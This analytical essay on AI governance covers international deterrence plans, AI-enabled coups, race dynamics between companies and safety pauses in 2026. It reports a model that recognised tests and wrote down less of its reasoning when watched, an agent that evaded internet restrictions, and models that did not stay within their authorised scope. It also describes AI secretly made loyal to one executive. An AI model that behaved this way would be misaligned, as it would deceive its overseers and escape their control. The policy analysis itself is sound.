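Unused algorithms, as well as compute, could fuel a rapid takeoff if someone broke the agreement. Companies would publish algorithms that the two governments considered too dangerous to use, and a violator could start using all of them at once. More countries and companies would also acquire enough chips to attempt a rapid takeoff during the 2030s. Each might then break the agreement because it feared that another was about to.

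Plan A relies on each country being able to destroy its rival's data centres. Davidson sees several ways this could fail.

- **Late detection.** A violator could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. It could also copy its new model and algorithms to a safe place before its data centres came under attack, and then use them to win the race to rebuild.
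- **Slow destruction.** The violator could prepare in advance by disabling the chips' shutdown mechanisms. It could then disrupt the other side's forces and send troops to defend the data centres.
- **Reluctance to strike.** Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough, because a violator that still had its chip factories and robots could soon replace them. Carrying out the threat could therefore cost both countries most of their economies.

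He proposes a fix for each problem. Developers everywhere could train their AI systems to refuse to look for holes in the monitoring, although the people improving the monitoring would need AI help to find those same holes. A country could keep its forces away from the foreign territory where its data centres were, so that it couldn't defend them quickly.

That arrangement becomes harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, it might build some data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones only China could reach, and China and Europe could cheat together.

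Davidson worries most about the decision to strike. In 2040 the United States would have less than twice as much compute as China. If both lost everything exposed to attack, leaving only their protected reserves, the United States would have ten times as much. Punishing a violation would therefore strengthen the American position relative to China's, at least in compute, whichever country did the punishing, so the threat should deter China more than it deters the United States.

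His suggested fix is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat much more believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of the world economy before anyone had checked it. The plan would also contradict the principle Bessent says Trump and Xi accepted in Shenzhen.

Davidson raised the dry tinder problem with the AI Futures Project when he commented on a draft. He says the project is well aware of it and made the threat of destruction central to the plan for that reason. His own alternative limits hardware instead of software. To make leaks less useful under it, he suggests favouring algorithms that need very large numbers of chips, or designing software that runs badly on any hardware except the legal projects' own.

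Despite these objections, Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A. He thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another form of deterrence, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". They expect a country to sabotage a rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. The country might begin with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the rival's data centres. Since every country could expect to be sabotaged in this way, none should try to reach superintelligence alone.

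A government could threaten to sabotage a rival's training runs without a treaty, and it could start small. A cyberattack that ruined a training run would harm the attacker far less than losing its own data centres, factories and robots, so the threat is easier to believe than Plan A's. The proposal also doesn't require the world to build up a huge stock of compute first. But the attacker would have no inspectors in the rival's data centres, so it would have to judge from its own intelligence how close the rival was to dangerous AI. It might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

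Carlsmith credits the proposal with growing out of existing rivalries and needing no central control. But at first glance he finds it dangerously unstable, partly because countries might learn to defend their projects against sabotage. More forceful attacks could also start a war between great powers. Even if sabotage kept both countries from superintelligence, neither could easily show the other that its next step was safe, so it is hard to see how the standoff would end without some agreement.

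### A few years or several decades

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks the case for restraint is strong in principle. Some AI systems may be safe to build only after years of further research, and a civilisation that could coordinate well would take those years. He calculates that a well-run delay would be worthwhile if each year cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he thinks the first few years could easily do. He argues that opponents who admit humanity might need such a delay to survive, but refuse to plan for one, are planning to die if it is needed.

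He worries that restraint could make things worse in practice. Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries, either because they slowed down alone or because an agreement gave their rivals time and information. Enforcing an agreement could concentrate too much power. A clumsy attempt at restraint might turn people against safety measures without making anyone safer. If a long pause ended suddenly, society could face years of accumulated AI progress at once.

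Carlsmith still supports serious work on restraint, including the most ambitious international efforts, but he disagrees with people who would give up technical safety research to campaign for a ban. He wants governments to start building the ability to slow down now, and to decide at each stage whether further delay would do more good than harm. Even a pause that lasted only a few years would help, because he expects those first years to be the most valuable for alignment research.

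He is much less confident about a pause lasting decades, which MIRI wants governments to prepare for. Political leaders change, and secret research on algorithms would have more time to catch up. Plan A's ten years fall between the two. Governments might be able to keep an agreement long enough if trustworthy AI researchers could finish the work within a few years of a pause. Otherwise, the agreement would have to survive changes of government and growing temptations to cheat in both countries.

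## Whether solving alignment would be enough

Suppose governments never make such an agreement, but a careful developer solves alignment, so that its AI systems do what their owners intend even when they are far more capable than people. Those systems would be very unlikely to take over the world. But their owners could still use them to harm other people, and the developer couldn't force other companies to make their AI safe. Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, world leaders would probably want years to deal with concentrated power, deliberate misuse and mass unemployment.

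### Seizing power with loyal AI

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs the help of many people, and some of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could order its automated researchers to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could make its successors loyal too, including some that would later control military robots. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into the army's weapons. They might not need many weapons, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

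*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how this could begin inside a company, with an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to its next-generation system.

If alignment means only that AI does what its owner intends, solving it would make AI-assisted coups easier. People are less likely to attempt a coup with AI systems that obviously might not obey them. To prevent coups, developers would have to make AI put the law above its owner's orders. In one of Forethought's examples, a government hurrying to keep up with a rival's army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. In some circumstances, the robots then carry out illegal orders.

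Countries can do much to prevent AI-assisted coups without a treaty. Forethought recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties and share their best models with several independent organisations. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that nobody commands enough of it to seize power alone. Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many, but not all, of these protections.

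An agreement between states could make a coup less likely by reducing the pressure to automate armies quickly. But it could make a coup easier if it gathered all advanced AI in one project, because the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead. Forethought advises against centralising development unless other risks make it necessary. MIRI's researchers propose a halt that would end with a single international project, so they would have to show that the danger of misalignment justifies centralising development.

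### Weapons that are cheap to use

Some technologies favour attackers because an attack takes few resources, while a defence has to protect everyone. The MIRI researchers think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of insect-sized drones carrying explosives or poison. One drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, so somebody might build them quickly and in secret.

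Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups could each release an engineered disease, and that each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one release that year would be 63%. A defence that stopped nine attacks out of ten would reduce the yearly chance of a successful attack to 9.5%, but the chance of at least one success over ten years would still be 63%. To keep the risk low, defenders would have to keep improving, or someone would have to reduce the number of groups able to attack.

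Even where defence would eventually win, it may come too late. For example, AI might be able to attack critical computer systems before other AI has found and fixed the weaknesses in those systems.

A careful developer can train its model to refuse to help with such weapons, but a less careful one in another country might not, and anyone with a copy of an open model could try to train the refusals out of it. Rules would therefore have to apply wherever someone could develop the weapon. That requires cooperation between states, though perhaps only at the least ambitious of Amodei's four levels, a ban on dangerous uses. Such a ban would be hard to enforce once capable models were running on computers everywhere.

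### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers get their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to educate people and listen to them. If AI did all this work, people would have less money to influence what companies produced, and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted. People as a whole could therefore lose control even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

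One comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. It suggests that this independence tends to weaken democracy but does not always do so. Norway has a lot of oil and has stayed democratic, though it was a democracy before it found any and still taxes its workers heavily.

Redistribution would keep people from becoming poor but might not give them back their influence. In *AI 2040*, the Citizen's Dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices, according to Astral Codex Ten. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on payments like these depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Plan A would slow AI down and give people more time to prepare for this problem, but it wouldn't remove it.

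Competition between countries makes the problem harder to solve. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems can own and taxing the income from AI. These measures would reduce AI's economic value, so a country that adopted them alone could fall behind those that didn't. The measures would therefore need international coordination to succeed, and even then limits on AI's influence would probably be only stopgaps.

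*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption. An enforced halt would interrupt that progress, and a public backlash over job losses might too.

### A rival's fear of being left behind

A country that expects its rival to become overwhelmingly powerful may decide to fight while it still can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this old explanation of war to AI. A government might fear losing its ability to deter an attack if its rival's AI located its nuclear submarines or built an impenetrable missile defence. A rival's faster economic growth could also cause alarm. Scott Alexander points out that if two economies started equal and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large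 as the second after ten years.

AI also makes it harder to judge which side is stronger. Governments can count missiles and planes, but they can't easily tell how much a better model would help in a war, so both sides might start fighting believing they would win.

The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect espionage to end any advantage quickly. But a government that wrongly fears a first strike may still start a war by launching its own weapons.

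Solving alignment could make this danger worse. A superintelligence that nobody can control threatens both the United States and China, which gives them a shared reason to stop, but one that reliably obeys the US government mainly threatens China.

Scher and Thiergart imagine a case like this at the end of their study of verification. An American company, working with the government, builds AI that can do almost any remote job. China threatens war if development continues, and the United States agrees to let China verify that it is going slowly. Most of the monitoring takes place in America because China has few chips. The United States might share some of the economic benefits with China.

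This danger needs an agreement more clearly than the other three. A country can't reassure its rival just by controlling its own AI well, because the rival fears what the country will do with that control. The country also has to promise not to use its advantage and give the rival some way to check that it keeps the promise.

### Whether governance comes in the end

Scher and Thiergart conclude that some form of international governance "seems inevitable" if humanity develops powerful AI and avoids catastrophe, and they suggest this holds even if a company solves alignment first. In another of their stories, set in the 2030s, an American company automates AI research, solves all the key technical problems of alignment and builds a superhuman system. The system then sets up global monitoring so that nobody can build misaligned AI but people still have democratic access to advanced AI.

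They don't specify who gives the system this task. If the company's leaders do, a few unelected people will be policing the whole world. If the American government does, other countries may regard the monitoring as conquest, and those with nuclear weapons may resist it. If many governments decide together, the plan still requires an international agreement.

A superhuman system couldn't avoid this problem through intelligence alone. Even in the story, the monitoring takes time to develop and needs a great deal of trust and political support. A company could lose a six-month lead before foreign governments agreed to let anyone monitor their chips.

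"Inevitable" also seems too strong. Scher and Thiergart offer the story as a plausible future, not their main prediction. Several countries with aligned AI might deter one another, as nuclear powers do now. Defences might also become so good that a rogue project could do little harm.

Even if the world will eventually need an international regime, governments don't necessarily have to create it before AI overtakes the best human researchers. One could argue that superintelligent advisers would design it better.

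### Better institutions with AI's help

The best argument for the research route, despite these dangers, is that AI could speed up defences and help governments make better decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if AI forecasts prove accurate, people might also trust AI on questions that are harder to check.

AI could also help rivals negotiate. Governments often hide what they would accept because revealing it would weaken their position. Two AI negotiators could exchange this information, report only the deal they reached and delete everything else. Other AI systems could check that both sides kept the deal, or enforce it. Rendall and colleagues also think AI could help monitor arms control, though they still want the United States to avoid provoking a race.

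Plan A relies on similar hopes. According to Astral Codex Ten, it imagines that AI forecasters will convince voters and politicians to support policies they would otherwise reject. There is some evidence that AI can change people's minds. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. A later study found that the main reason was GPT-4's ability to cite relevant facts. But there are fewer facts to cite about a treaty that depends on what a rival will do ten years from now, and politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty.

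Institutions may also be too slow to use the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If history since 1925 had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Even if AI had written him excellent advice in that time, he couldn't have read and discussed it ten times faster.

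Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, worries that AI will accelerate technology more than wisdom. Even if AI of roughly human ability were aligned, people would then have more chances to make serious mistakes without getting better at avoiding them. He suggests research on making AI better at philosophy. One response is that people fight mainly over limited resources, so abundance would do more for peace than philosophy would. Dai answers that ideology also causes wars, and that Russia invaded Ukraine despite its trade with Europe.

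His worry is consistent with Carlsmith's doubts about whether people would recognise good conceptual work by AI. If they can't, AI may become good at inventing weapons well before anyone can trust its advice on whether to build them.

### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI is aligned, people can leave some of the other problems to it, but not all of them. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, achieves little if AI will soon do the same work much faster. But people have to start working on a problem earlier if it will arrive before AI can help with it, or if the opportunity to solve it will disappear.

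| Problem | Can it wait for more capable AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs | Mostly | AI will search much faster |
| Governing nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late |
| Preventing a seizure of power | No | Somebody could seize power with less capable AI and then control its successors |
| Setting rules for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting precedents now |
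| Training officials and building institutions | No | This takes years even with good advice |
| Sharing power between the United States and China | No | The winner would have little reason to share |

People can sometimes deliberately postpone a problem. For example, countries could agree not to send missions to settle space beyond the Solar System until they had used superintelligence to think about how to govern it.

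The view that agreements will become easier later is hardest to defend for agreements to share power. Before either country knows who will win, each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. If a country's benefit grows with the square root of its share, and having everything is worth 1, the guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. But once a country has won, sharing would leave it with less than it already has.

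AI could therefore make a treaty easier to negotiate and verify, but also make the strongest country less willing to sign one. Leaders could promise now to share the benefits and respect each other's sovereignty, but MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises believable would be very hard. AI might help make them believable, if it were good enough before either country had won.

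### The danger of an oppressive authority

An authority able to stop dangerous AI everywhere could itself become oppressive. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI could help a regime keep its values from changing. The regime could use AI surveillance to find dissenters, and it could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies so that the workforce stayed loyal. If two governments had AI systems enforce a treaty indefinitely, they could be stuck with it even if they came to regret it. Under an oppressive global authority, people would also have nowhere to flee and no foreign government to help them.

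Plan A's ending carries some of this risk, because the AI systems would have the power to stop a coup. Any system that stops every coup also protects whoever is in office, so it would need some way to tell a coup from a justified uprising. Kulveit and colleagues count the threat of revolution as one of the last checks people have on a state. In Alexander's account, people would debate which values the AI systems should have, and each country might choose its own. These choices would need to be right before the handoff, because people might be unable to correct a mistake afterwards.

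To keep governments from abusing the monitoring, the MIRI researchers suggest narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries and openness about how it works. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. This shows that a democracy can tolerate such powers, but ideas for better algorithms are easier to hide than uranium, so officials might keep asking for wider powers to look for them.

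MIRI argues that the present race could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. This is persuasive if one group is likely to get far ahead, but less so if several companies and countries stay about level, since each would limit what the others could do.

The danger from a global authority would also depend on what it controlled. A country could expel inspectors who only counted chips and reported violations, but nobody could easily remove an authority that had the only superhuman AI system, as the one in Scher and Thiergart's story might. MIRI's draft is closer to the inspection model, although its members could also disrupt other countries' AI projects. Plan A would spread advanced AI among many countries, which should make it harder for any one body to dominate them.

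Developers could build other protections into AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that models should refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse to break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for models like those of 2024 after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

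Governments could also set an agreement to expire on a fixed date unless they renewed it. The agreement would then be less likely to lock in bad values, but each renewal would give any country that wanted to resume the race a chance to leave.

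## Whether careful developers hold back under competition

Until a treaty or law binds its rivals, a company that slows down for safety does so alone. The research route depends on the leading company slowing down anyway, just when its AI is most valuable for other things. In 2025 and 2026 the leading AI companies loosened some of their promises to hold back, but they also paused training and withheld models several times.

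### Why slowing down alone is costly

Suppose two AI companies are level and each business is worth 100. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the other, so its business falls to 80 and its rival's rises to 120. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both is 2% if both slow down, 6% if only one does and 10% if neither does. With these invented numbers, each company can expect:

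| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 0.98 × 100 = 98 | 0.94 × 80 = 75.2 |
| Company races | 0.94 × 120 = 112.8 | 0.90 × 100 = 90 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race together, but each does better by racing, no matter what the other does. This calculation leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so a company that cared about them would have a stronger reason to slow down.

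In this example, a company whose rival was racing would slow down only if it would lose less than about 4% of its business by doing so. Amodei's "race to the top" could reduce that loss, because a reputation for caution may attract researchers. Automated research could increase it. Rodriguez (2026) points out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a company that paused for a month could fall several months' worth of research behind a rival whose AI did all its research.

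The leaders' view of the danger also affects whether they hold back. If the chance of catastrophe were 20% when one company raced and 35% when both did, each would do slightly better by slowing down, provided it trusted the other to do the same.

### Promises that allow for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company prepares for dangerous capabilities in its models. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

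Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the provision when it appeared. Rodriguez paraphrases it as permission to cut corners when someone else does. That leaves out the provision's conditions, though OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The provision makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help them. But a rival's carelessness is no reason to relax precautions against losing control of a model, because each additional misaligned model is another chance of disaster.

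OpenAI has already disagreed with outsiders about what its framework requires. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts said in February 2026 that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that a model with high cybersecurity risk needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly worked independently for days. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the framework that month and described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock-market listing.

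Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that Anthropic might have had to pause while its competitors continued. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it had eased the policy to avoid slowing development.

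The new policy is compatible with the research route, since a company can hardly use a lead it doesn't have. There is also a reasonable case against rigid promises, because precautions chosen in 2023 might turn out to be useless for later models. But Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a rival is close, which is when the company is most tempted to continue and outsiders most need such a promise. Anthropic also has to judge how large its lead is, which is hard when competitors keep their best models private.

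### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

Anthropic began holding back its Mythos model in the same month that it dropped its promise. It waited until June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to a post by Amodei that Tech Trenches quotes. This is evidence that a company may hold back without a rule requiring it, although the estimate of the loss is Amodei's own. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

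OpenAI slowed its model development in August, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stopped deployment-focused training of its latest models for two weeks and began to rewrite the framework. In a later statement, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Rodriguez calls the pause expensive and admirable. But OpenAI's research slowed less than its work on Astra, because extra computing for other models made up most of the difference.

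OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. By Rodriguez's second-hand account, outside testers had found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers had not shown that Astra was dangerous, but they told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether it was safe. OpenAI could have waited for better tests, but released the model anyway.

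Later that month OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on September 20, when an agent in training evaded internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

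OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore acted before this model had harmed anyone outside the company, but after two months of incidents involving its other models.

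By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one of them. Amodei called the delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse. The company still had new products to sell, because it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

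When Amodei said that no incident had prompted a delay, he was talking about the next model's pretraining. Public criticism was growing by then, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. The protest can't have caused the training delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors on October 26. It is unclear whether criticism influenced the pause on releases.

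| What the company held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | February to June | Anthropic's own choice, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI's deployment-focused training | Two weeks in August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | From September, with no end date | Unauthorised behaviour by its agents |
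| GPT-6.1 Astra | October release shelved | Internal tests, after earlier incidents |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Until filters against misuse improve | Risk of misuse, during growing public criticism |

In three of the five steps, a company held back a product. A company that withholds a product loses revenue, but it can keep using the model for its own research, as Anthropic did with unreleased models in 2026. Its private lead may even grow, because competitors can't learn from a model they haven't seen. To delay dangerous AI, a company also has to limit training or internal use.

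OpenAI's August pause lasted a few weeks. Under Greenblatt's Plan C, a company would spend most of a lead of two to nine months on safety, but it would stop only when its AI can take over research, and no company has reached that point. Companies have accepted modest losses, usually after something has gone wrong, but they haven't yet had to choose between safety and losing the race.

### Answering to shareholders

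Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November in the largest stock-market listing on record. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reported that, at the opening, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe and would stay under human control. Investors could now make delaying a model more expensive for the company by selling their shares in response.

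Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on November 30 after it announced the training delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day because it was joining the MSCI global indexes, so nobody knows how much of the rise was due to the announcement. The delay was also only six weeks, which is too short to show much about investors' patience. Amodei considers it substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Investors might react very differently to a delay long enough for Anthropic to lose its place among those companies.

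Anthropic has some protection against shareholders because an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of its seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The seven co-founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

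Many of Anthropic's early employees joined because they cared about safety, but they would now lose money if a long pause lowered the share price. Employees own an estimated $232 billion of the company's shares, so a 10% fall would cost them about $23 billion.

### Whether safety-focused companies help

Amodei argues that Anthropic makes AI less dangerous than it would be without the company. Competitors can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Competitors have also copied some of its practices. For example, OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic made the same promise. Amodei says the accord that the White House reached with AI companies in September encouraged similar steps across the industry.

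More than 1,000 people have signed a statement rejecting Anthropic's claim to be a safe company. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the statement's central charge, that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The signatories include three Nobel or Turing prizewinners, but also a co-founder of the rival company xAI and a prominent advocate of faster AI development. They do not all agree on how fast AI should be developed.

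The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* claims that Anthropic has advanced recursive self-improvement more aggressively than any other company, by focusing on AI that writes code. It also notes that Anthropic told investors its faster development was "strengthening our leadership position". METR's findings confirm that Anthropic has sped up, but they don't show that it made its competitors do the same. OpenAI's rate of improvement had roughly doubled about a year before Anthropic's did.

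In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. They could be right even if Anthropic were more careful than its rivals, because the leading company is the most likely to build a dangerous system first. Judging whether Anthropic has done more good than harm requires comparing the present race with the one that would have happened without it.

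It is hard to tell how much difference even Anthropic's first investors made. Some of them backed the company because of its concern for safety. In a 2025 forum discussion, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one of them argued that the founders would have raised as much money without that support. The investor thought safety-minded backers might have helped with recruitment, and said that people who fund safety work often debate whether a grant will help or hurt. If others would have supplied the money, these investors did little to speed up the race, but they also can't take much credit for Anthropic's good practices.

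Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Anthropic says in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it has supported state laws requiring AI developers to publish their safety practices. It also opposes letting Congress override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Both accounts could be true, because a company can ask for a weaker bill and then support the result.

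The critics add that Anthropic's leaders fund so much safety research that researchers are afraid to criticise the company. The co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which could increase their influence. Many people were still willing to sign the statement, but we can't tell from the signatures how many others stayed silent.

Whether a careful company does more good than harm by competing depends on how much it speeds up dangerous AI and how much its precautions reduce the danger, both in its own models and at companies that copy them. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each extra year of preparation would lower it by two percentage points. A careful company that brings dangerous AI six months closer raises the chance by one point. If it is one of five companies equally likely to build the dangerous system, and its precautions halve the danger from its own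 models, it also lowers the chance by two points, so it does more good than harm even if nobody copies it. If it brings dangerous AI two years closer, it raises the chance by four points, and other companies would have to adopt enough of its precautions to remove the remaining two.

The more useful an extra year would be, the more harm a careful company does by speeding up the field. Amodei thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, so on his own view any acceleration Anthropic causes now is very harmful. He can consistently argue that acceleration did less harm in 2023, when he thinks researchers couldn't have used the time well, but that argument doesn't apply to 2026.

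Better evidence could come from the order in which companies act. If Anthropic improves the field, its competitors are likely to adopt its practices soon after it does, including burdensome ones. Whether they copy its 14-day waiting period will be a better test than whether they admit evaluators, because waiting slows their research. If Anthropic mainly speeds up the field, competitors are likely to start their own training runs earlier when it pulls ahead and feel less pressure when it holds a model back.

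Investigators could check this by studying the months in which Anthropic withheld Mythos. They would need competitors' planning records as well as release dates, because companies change release dates for many reasons. They could settle more of the argument about lobbying by comparing successive drafts of each bill with the changes Anthropic requested.

### What outsiders can and can't compel

The employees' open letter of July 2026 gave company leaders evidence that many of their competitors' staff also wanted the means to slow down. A leader might then worry less about losing researchers during a pause. But the employees asked the government to act, and the letter doesn't require companies to do anything.

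Employees can put more pressure on a company by leaving it. The Los Angeles Times describes Amodei's September essay as a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His resignation may have helped change what Anthropic's chief executive said in public. Slowing a company of over 5,000 people takes many more resignations, and employees who leave lose their influence over how it builds its models.

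Embedded evaluators can tell a company whether its rival has slowed down. In the two-company example, knowing this would change the company's best choice only if the danger were large. With risks of 20% and 35%, it would do better to slow down once it knew its rival had, but it would still gain by racing with the much lower risks in the table. METR has shown that such evaluators can publish findings a company might not welcome. But they can't stop a training run, and they see only what the company lets them see. OpenAI's release of Astra shows that a company can also proceed despite hearing outside testers' doubts.

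On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It sets some common standards for direct competitors, including companies that have said less about safety than Anthropic. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though a signatory that broke its word would risk embarrassment. Amodei's November proposals go further, calling for mandatory tests and limits on self-improvement.

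On November 12 a coalition of nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop them from developing AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. If the groups won, a court order could make all five slow down at once, so none would lose customers or staff to the others by being careful. The order wouldn't bind Chinese developers or American companies that the groups hadn't sued.

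## What delay would cost

A slowdown would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) argued that powerful AI could bring a century of scientific and social progress in five to ten years. As McCarty recounts in *Levers for Biological Progress*, he imagined that it would prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminate most cancers. It might also treat mental illness and lengthen lives. But Lockwood quotes him as "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year".

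Delay could also prolong poverty. Amodei thought AI could speed up growth in developing countries, though spreading the benefits fairly would take deliberate effort. Suppose a poor country's income would grow by 4% a year without advanced AI, doubling in about 18 years, and by 10% a year with it, doubling in about seven. If the faster growth began a year late, income in every later year would be about 5% lower than without the delay.

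### How much safety a year has to buy

About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.24%.

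The threshold is a little lower when the danger is high, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the chance of catastrophe is about 20%, the threshold is 0.6 points. Other assumptions change it more:

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.76 points |
| AI would prevent half of them | 0.38 points |
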